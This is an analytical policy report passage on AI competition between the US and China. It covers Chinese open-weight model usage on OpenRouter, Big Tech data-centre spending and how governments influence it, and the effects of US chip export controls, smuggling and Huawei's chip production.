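The most quoted evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from dozens of developers through one connection and counts the tokens that pass through it. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of its tokens at the end of 2024 and more than half by 2026, with a share of about 61% "among the top models".

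The rise is real, but the two percentages are shares of different things. The low figure comes from a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that Chinese open models had 1.2% of usage in late 2024 and nearly 30% at times in 2025. ARY News reported the result in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, a headline that presents one platform's traffic as worldwide. The 61% figure was circulating by February 2026, when *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported it, along with 2.45 trillion weekly tokens for one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5. That model's traffic had nearly tripled, mainly because programmers were using it to write code.

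A share "among the top models" leaves out every model below the cut-off, which can change the result a great deal. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that six of the nine busiest models in the week to 22 November were Chinese. They handled 111 trillion tokens and the three American models handled 19 trillion, so the Chinese share of the top nine was about 85%. But OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens that week, so those six models handled only 53% of the total. The full Chinese share was above 53%, because some of the less-used models were Chinese too. One DeepSeek model accounted for almost a third of all traffic.

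OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. Its data exclude access bought directly from developers or through cloud companies, and all use of consumer apps such as ChatGPT. A bank that has settled on Claude has little reason to use OpenRouter. The service appeals most to programmers who switch between models and look for the lowest price, and open-weight models suit them well because several companies compete to host each one. The data therefore probably exaggerate the Chinese share. They also omit copies that run on users' own machines, which understates the Chinese share by an unknown amount.

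Counting tokens also favours cheap models. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and resend their earlier work to the model at each step. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents made only 21% of the requests. When each step repeats so much text, price matters a lot, and users give most of the work to cheap models.

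The ranking by spending is very different. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of November, up from 31% a year earlier, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, attributes 83% of open-weight use to seven Chinese developers. But closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. On those figures, customers paid about ten times as much per token for a closed model as for an open-weight one. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic alone had about 12% of the tokens and roughly half of the revenue. The figures support the conclusion that Chinese models have become the usual choice for cheap, high-volume work among programmers who shop around, but not that 61% of the world's AI use is Chinese.

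They also provide little evidence about whether American restrictions caused the rise. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that denying technology to China may have forced its companies to build cheaper, open alternatives. That is plausible for chips, but months after OpenAI's block on China took effect in July 2024, Chinese open models still had barely 1% of OpenRouter's traffic. Their share grew in 2025, once DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI offered strong models at low prices. Programmers in Brazil or Germany could use OpenAI throughout, so its absence from China does not explain why they chose DeepSeek.

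### Influence with and without an off switch

Hosted access gives American companies, and through them the US government, both of the powers over a hub that Farrell and Newman describe. It also brings in most of the money. But customers know they can be cut off. After America's allies lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, DW quoted French president Emmanuel Macron as saying that France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called it unwise to have only one option. Both were reacting to a sudden government order, not to the companies' own lists, which had excluded the same few countries for years without much protest from anyone else. Predictable exclusions seem to damage goodwill toward the United States far less than abrupt ones.

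Open weights help Chinese models spread abroad but give China very little control over how they are used. Beijing cannot switch off Singapore's copy of Qwen or read what people type into it, and Alibaba earns nothing from it directly. China keeps some influence, because whatever Alibaba trained into the model about politically sensitive subjects stays there unless the user trains it out. Programmers who have built their tools around Qwen will also want the next version, which Alibaba could decide not to publish. But they would keep the version they have, and they could move to a competitor's model more easily than a customer who had never held the weights.

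The larger effect may be on American influence. A government that loses a hosted American model can now fall back on a Chinese one, so the threat to withdraw access matters only to the extent that the American model is better. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that China was about six months behind the frontier. A country could tolerate that lag indefinitely for summarising documents, but it could be a serious disadvantage when the country needs to find flaws in its power grid before an attacker with the newest model does.

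## How does private investment decide how much AI is built, and where?

America's lead in AI models depends heavily on how much compute its companies can buy, and four of them provide most of the money. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect their capital expenditure for 2026 to total $720 billion to $740 billion. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mostly data centres and the chips inside them.

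### From investors to training runs

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic raises money from investors and spends much of it renting compute from cloud companies, which buy the chips and build or lease the data centres. Some of this money comes from the cloud companies themselves and returns to them as payment for their services. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which rents compute from both.

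Smaller cloud companies called neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that customers of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, have signed contracts worth about $132.5 billion in future revenue. Lenders accept such contracts as evidence that the chips will earn back their cost, so a neocloud can borrow money for a building in 2026 because a developer has promised to rent compute in 2028.

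The largest companies also use other people's money. Meta will pay only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has promised to cover payments if tenants cannot make them, and its quarterly filing lists $98.5 billion of such guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

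Once the chips are running, the developer divides its share of computing power between serving customers, running experiments and training new models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development, and that the final training runs of released models took less than half of that $5 billion. Investors limit how much compute a developer has, but the developer decides how much of it to use for making more capable models.

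### Checking the $725 billion estimate

The figure of $725 billion, which Graylin and Rosenwasser use for AI infrastructure spending in 2026, matches a Financial Times tally of company forecasts from the spring. Tom's Hardware reports that this tally was 77% above the previous year's record of $410 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, has collected the companies' later forecasts and results:

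| Company | Forecast for 2026, in January | Forecast for 2026, in October | Spent July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210.2 billion |

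The estimate has held up well, partly by luck. Microsoft has cut its planned spending from $190 billion in the spring to $170 billion, while Alphabet raised its forecast in July, according to S&P Global (2026). The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher total of $828 billion, but that is the upper end of a range for five companies.

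These sums are an imperfect measure of AI construction. Amazon's total includes its shops and warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Meta's total includes some lease payments, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Higher memory chip prices also pushed up the forecasts at Microsoft and Meta in the spring, so part of the increase since January bought no extra compute.

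### Private spending and public research budgets

Governments spend far less on AI research than private investors spend on AI. US civilian agencies have recently reported spending about $3 billion a year, and the European Commission says it contributes €1 billion (roughly $1.2 billion) a year. China publishes no comparable total. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research, including defence, was between $2 billion and $8.4 billion in 2018. The figure has probably risen since.

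Taking $730 billion as the middle of the companies' forecasts gives:

- United States: 730 ÷ 3 ≈ 243
- European Union: 730 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 608
- China, at the top of the 2018 range: 730 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 87
- All three together: 730 ÷ 12.6 ≈ 58

The four companies plan to spend about 58 times as much as the three governments combined. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance in research, because the companies are mostly buying machines and the governments are mostly paying researchers. The US figure also excludes defence, and the EU figure excludes member states' own spending.

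Public spending on machines is a fairer comparison. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese government bodies would put up to 400 billion yuan, about $56 billion, into AI capital expenditure that year, which would bring the ratio for China down to about 13. The EU plans a €20 billion fund for a few very large computing centres, an amount the four American companies would spend in about 12 days. China's government can plausibly influence how much its country builds by paying for it, but Washington and Brussels, at their present budgets, have to influence how companies spend their own money.

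### Why spending now settles the next decade

Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft spends a larger share on short-lived assets. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that these assets, mainly processors, made up about three-quarters of its quarterly spending.

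Private investment fixes the location of AI development for longer than it fixes a company's capability. A company that stops buying chips will fall behind within a few years. But a data center's building, power lines and cooling outlast its first chips, and putting new chips into it is usually easier than starting again in another country. A government that loses a site in 2026 may therefore also lose the several generations of chips that would have been installed there.

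Contracts also commit the companies to future spending. Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other things, including video rights, and has signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. Some of these commitments run past 2031. If a new government wanted less construction, much of it would already be under contract, and cancelling would cost the companies money.

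A company cannot build AI capacity faster just by spending more. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, below its own forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Its finance chief blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply. The head of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, named electricity, permits and skilled labour as the limits, and governments have some influence over all three.

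### Stargate UAE

A company choosing a foreign site wants plenty of electricity soon, land, quick permits, customers within reach and, if it plans to use American chips, an export licence. A wealthy local partner helps a great deal. Abu Dhabi offered most of this.

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in the Emirates with a planned 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Stargate UAE is to use 1 gigawatt of that. G42, an AI company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

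The Emirati side pays for the construction, but American companies were to get most of the compute. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement between the governments allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. OpenAI said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

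Exporting the chips to Abu Dhabi required licences from the US Commerce Department. The department gave its first approvals for American companies' projects in autumn 2025, and in November it authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That was a small fraction of the numbers discussed in May, so the US government could still slow the project or stop it growing.

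Washington also used the deal to attract investment. The UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It is doubtful that this changed much, because Emirati capital was already coming to the United States, though perhaps less would have come without the deal. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, had become a founding investor in OpenAI's American Stargate project in January 2025, four months before the agreement.

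### Tax breaks in Virginia

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and exempts their equipment from sales tax. To qualify, a company normally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption cost about $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's audit commission.

Companies complied with the conditions because they would otherwise lose the exemption. The commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. This is unusually good evidence that the exemption steered investment, although the estimate rests on a model of how companies choose sites. The state wanted economic growth, and in 2024 the commission credited the industry with about 74,000 jobs, most in construction rather than in running the finished centres.

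But most of that investment would presumably have gone to another state. Dozens of states offer similar exemptions, so each state's spending partly offsets its neighbours' offers, and the country gets few extra data centres for the money. Some states have begun to reconsider, with Illinois and Ohio having paused tax incentives by July 2026.

Federal tax law more directly affects how much AI is built. Since 2025, American companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of a server in the year they buy it. This makes building cheaper everywhere in the country, but spending was already rising steeply before Congress passed the change.

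### Dublin's electricity grid

Ireland tried to limit data centres by restricting their access to the grid. In November 2021 its energy regulator told EirGrid, the grid operator, to judge new applications by whether the local network could handle the demand and whether the data centre could generate its own power. EirGrid then effectively stopped offering data centres new connections around Dublin and did not expect to resume before 2028.

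A company can hardly disobey a restriction on new grid connections, because a data centre cannot run without electricity. Some developers responded by turning to the gas network to generate their own power. The restriction's effect on electricity use was slow and weak. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies that already held contracts kept building and filling their sites. In December 2025 the regulator opened the way to new connections for data centres that provide generation or storage to match their demand.

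The Irish case suggests that permits and grid connections are a government's strongest tool for influencing where projects are built, if it acts before contracts are signed. They work better for stopping a project than for attracting one. China's government goes further and directs computing centres towards its western provinces.

American states have also been moving towards restricting data centres. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill for the first statewide moratorium. California, Ohio, Utah and Florida have laws on how data centres and other customers share grid costs. These cost-sharing laws protect households' bills but do not stop a company from building if it is willing to pay.

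### Screening investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can make foreign investors sell stakes that threaten national security. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the committee had forced Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain, a Californian start-up designing AI chips.

Prosperity7 complied, and it clearly would have kept the shares otherwise. It is harder to tell whether the order achieved its purpose, because the committee does not publish its reasons. If the committee wanted to keep one chip design away from a fund with links to China, it probably succeeded. The order did not keep Gulf states out of American AI, and the committee may never have meant it to. MGX has since invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Washington has encouraged Gulf investment in general.

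Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted outbound investment. Americans may not finance certain Chinese developers of advanced AI and must report some other investments. In June 2023, two months before President Biden ordered the new rules, the venture capital firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese business, which became an independent firm called HongShan.

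Sequoia split before there was a rule for it to comply with. Political pressure probably contributed, although the firm gave other reasons, including conflicts between companies in its portfolio. The effect on Chinese AI looks small. HongShan went on to back Moonshot AI, now one of China's leading developers, and could raise money outside the United States. In both cases, screening worked on the investor it targeted, but the industry that investor had funded raised money elsewhere.

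### A government shareholding in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel, the country's best-known chip manufacturer, in exchange for $8.9 billion it had already awarded the company as grants. Most of the grants were made under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories.

Intel complied by issuing the shares, but the government gained little influence over the company's decisions. It took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It also dropped construction milestones that Intel had accepted as conditions of its grants. However, the government can buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its factories. This makes a sale less attractive, though Intel had not announced one.

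The deal was meant to keep advanced chip manufacturing in the United States. It gave Intel cash sooner but did not bring it the large outside customers its factories needed. A month later, Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel and the two companies agreed to design products together, but Nvidia did not commit to having Intel make its AI chips.

A larger public stake with voting rights would be a different policy tool. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a 50% stake in the frontier developers. China's government already holds small stakes with special rights in some Chinese AI companies.

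### The fall in AI shares, autumn 2026

Investors can also discipline companies by selling their shares, as they tried to do in late October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, their worst one-day fall ever, after it reported that its capital spending had exceeded the cash from its operations. Amazon's fell about 7% after its results. Microsoft's rose about 4% because its cloud business was growing faster than expected, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Investors objected mainly to heavy spending without enough profit in sight.

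Shares fell again on 5 November, two days after American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 4.4%. Shares fell partly because investors expected governments to act, so it is hard to treat markets and governments as rival restraints. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, thought at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would now be dropped.

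The companies had changed their spending plans very little by the end of November. In the results that upset investors, Amazon kept its forecast of $220 billion for 2026 and expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) also reported that all three companies promised to continue spending while their shares fell. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but it did so because of the late deliveries. None of the four companies was due to report again until early 2027, so a cut made in response to the November fall in share prices might not yet be public.

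Any early change was more likely to be in where data centres are built. The day before the second fall, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was considering sites abroad. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports her remarks and Ives's forecast that the industry would still spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Ives now expected the growth in spending to peak that year, instead of in 2028 or 2029. If both are right, the votes will move some data centres to other countries and later slow the growth in total spending.

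Companies that depend on borrowing had more reason to worry. CoreWeave's shares fell 18% in two days, yet a week later the company raised its revenue forecast, said it was "largely sold out through 2027" and planned to borrow at least another $4 billion. Its shares regained more than they had lost. They were still down 23% for the year, and AI infrastructure shares in general were falling again in late November, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026).

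So far, a grid operator in Dublin has been more effective at stopping data centres than Wall Street investors have. That could change in 2027, because the four largest companies are running out of spare cash. Together they had $62 billion left after capital expenditure in the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Alphabet covered its third-quarter shortfall partly by selling $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A company that has to raise money from investors every quarter cannot ignore a falling share price for years, as it could if it paid for its data centres out of profits.

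If investors force AI companies to cut spending, the companies will cut whatever looks least profitable, which might be a reckless training run, safety research, or a data centre that a government had spent years trying to attract.

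## Have export controls on chips changed what gets built?

Export controls limit which chips a company can buy, depending on where it is and who owns it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them mainly to hold back AI development in China. The controls have clearly changed which chips Nvidia designs, where Chinese companies rent computing power, and what Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, can manufacture. It is much harder to show that they have held back Chinese models.

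### How a chip comes under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS also announces how it will treat licence applications for each destination. Under a "presumption of denial" it will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case" review gives the exporter a real chance of approval. A separate Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods and, often, many other items.

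Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the contract manufacturer TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to Singapore never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies American law to such chips if they were made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule also covers chips that TSMC might make for a Chinese designer. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this coverage to more chipmaking equipment and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

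### Calculating a chip's score

BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). To find it, one multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Only "dense" operations count, so manufacturers cannot use the doubled speeds they advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that is still the usual unit for comparing compute, performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

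1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The chip runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same. If a chip's score varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest.

Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Lower thresholds apply to chips that have high performance for their size, because a company could otherwise split one powerful chip into several weaker ones and export them all without a licence.

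### Chips designed to fit the rules

The first version of the rule, released on 7 October 2022, controlled a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed this data exchange and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 was as fast as the H100 at the calculations used to train AI models. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800s.

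BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the US rule a year later and dropped the test of connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The H20 scores about 2,370, just under one of the new thresholds of 2,400, but its very fast memory makes it better at running models than at training them.

Nvidia complied with both versions of the controls and designed chips it would otherwise have had no reason to build, so the controls pass the tests of compliance and change. But they did little for the government's aim in the first year, because Chinese developers could still legally buy chips nearly as useful as the restricted ones.

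### A worldwide rule that no company had to follow

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers and also controlled some models' weights. Close allies could import chips fairly freely, China could get almost none, and most other countries were each capped at about 790 million TPP up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

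Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies were unsure which parts still applied until BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

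The Diffusion Rule did not steer any company directly, because none ever had to comply with it. Abandoning the rule may have had more effect than issuing it. In the month it dropped the rule, the administration was discussing exports of up to 500,000 chips a year to the United Arab Emirates. That annual figure was at least ten times the country's three-year cap under the rule, although some approved companies would have been allowed to exceed the caps.

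### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 in China. In July the government agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to let the sales resume to get China to restart shipments of essential industrial materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could also restrict exports that the United States needed.

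President Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule that BIS (2026) published in January moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, is within both limits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP far above 21,000. Exporters must also show that the United States has enough supply and that the sale will not delay American orders, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. In nine months the government had gone from blocking the H20 to considering sales of a chip with nearly seven times its TPP.

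Chinese officials responded by discouraging their own developers from buying the H200, although it was better than any Chinese chip available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because a country that wanted the most capable models above all else would buy the better chip. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, similarly told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want to control the whole chain from chips to applications, and that AGI is not their goal.

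That describes the government's priorities fairly well, but not what Chinese companies want. The companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad, and some buyers were paying smugglers several times the American price. Turning down the H200 also did China less harm while its developers could rent the same or better chips in Malaysia. If Chinese officials still discourage purchases once renting becomes difficult, Graylin and Rosenwasser's conclusion will be much stronger.

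Beijing's response also weakens the argument for selling chips to China. Supporters, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect sales to keep China dependent on American technology, but sales can't do that if the Chinese government limits purchases.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until recently, an engineer at a Chinese company in Shanghai could train a model in Malaysia on chips that the company could not import, without anyone breaking American export law. BIS had issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Avdeev (2026), writing for the Russian site ServerNews and citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China rents foreign compute equivalent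 to about 1 million H100s in 2026, and that this would rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A new US rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web this was unheard of.

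The rule regulates the supply of chips to a data centre, because BIS has never treated renting as an export. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. An owner who bought chips for another purpose and later rents them to such customers can need a licence too. For the H100 the threshold works out at:

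12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Far fewer of the newest chips are needed to reach the threshold. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B300 at 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a score of 54,000. At that score, the threshold requires about 220 chips, or 28 of the usual eight-chip servers.

The threshold allows very little computing power for training. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold, and a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several owners, but it would struggle to combine them for one training run, and the rule adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres that share work. Data centres used to recommend products or videos for online shops and social media are exempt.

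Some of these requirements already apply. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed licences for new chips that they know will go to such data centres, except for some shipments already on their way. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Sales to buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports them.

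Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster. Most operators will want the next generation of Nvidia chips, and the US government can refuse to let them have it. The threat may not matter much to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

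In early December 2026 it was therefore too soon to say whether existing providers would comply, let alone whether Chinese developers would lose much compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that suppliers and investors were already pulling back from business connected with China. The rule or the scandal that broke just before it may have caused this.

### Megaspeed and the smuggling estimates

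Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's chips. US officials suspected it of passing some of the chips to China and were also investigating whether it supplied computing power to Chinese customers. Moving banned chips to China without a licence was clearly illegal, but under BIS's earlier opinions, renting out computers in Singapore or Malaysia generally was not. Some of the November rule's claims about past rentals contradict those opinions, but Morrison Foerster considers these claims open to challenge.

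Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also delayed a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed it to act. It finally listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on 23 November. By then Huang had resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board was reinstating him after 11 days, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

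If the reports are accurate, the weak point was enforcement, because the government already had the power to stop sales to Megaspeed and chose for months not to use it. This fits Lindblom's argument, since Nvidia is so important to the American economy that officials have good reason to protect it even while they investigate one of its customers.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) treated tens of thousands of chips as typical of even the highest estimates. Nanos and colleagues now say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China, which would be 750,000 to 1 million chips if each uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* gives a figure of $10 billion, which would buy about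 250,000 chips at $40,000 each. The last two estimates still differ by a factor of three or four.

Direct sightings prove that banned chips are in China but reveal little about how many. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that an Israeli security firm found 32 B300s, or four servers' worth, on systems linked to China Telecom's network.

Prices are better evidence of how far the controls restrict supply. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers there were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in late November, five to six times the American price. If smugglers could bring in as many servers as they liked, competition would push the price down, so the premium suggests that the controls keep supply well below demand. A buyer who pays it gets only a fifth or a sixth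 as much compute for the money. But these are asking prices from just after the new rule, when sellers may have expected a shortage, so the usual premium may be smaller.

### What Huawei can manufacture

Controls on chipmaking machines and memory have had a clearer effect than controls on the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the share at about 4% for 2026, using a deliberately very high assumption for Huawei's production, and projects a fall to 2% in 2027.

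SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to make comparable lithography machines before 2030. The more immediate constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which China's manufacturers have only begun to produce in quantity.

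These shortages have influenced Huawei's designs. The processor in its Ascend 950 consists of two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the previous model, probably because a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect. One version of the chip seems to use slower, more plentiful memory, so Huawei aims it at the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems has 384 chips spread over 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips. A company that could use TSMC's factories and buy all the Korean memory it wanted would have little reason to choose smaller pieces of silicon or slower memory.

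Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. Only a few companies make them, in the United States and in allied countries whose governments have their own controls. A lithography machine can fill a room and needs regular service from its maker, while a $40,000 chip fits in a suitcase.

The largest known failure of the controls happened at TSMC, which RAND says made about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei because it did not check a Chinese company ordering on Huawei's behalf. The silicon gave China computing power equal to about 1 million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. The failure came to light in 2024, and the November 2026 rule tightens the checks factories must make on Chinese designers.

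Huawei is also less self-sufficient than its output suggests. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips for 2026 will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as China produced, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

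### How much compute China has

Nobody knows how much AI computing capacity China has in total. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. *US vs China*, a compilation of public data, cites a March 2025 count by Epoch AI that found the equivalent of 850,000 H100s in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly eight to one. That count covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Neither figure shows who was using the chips, since a data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if its customers are Chinese.

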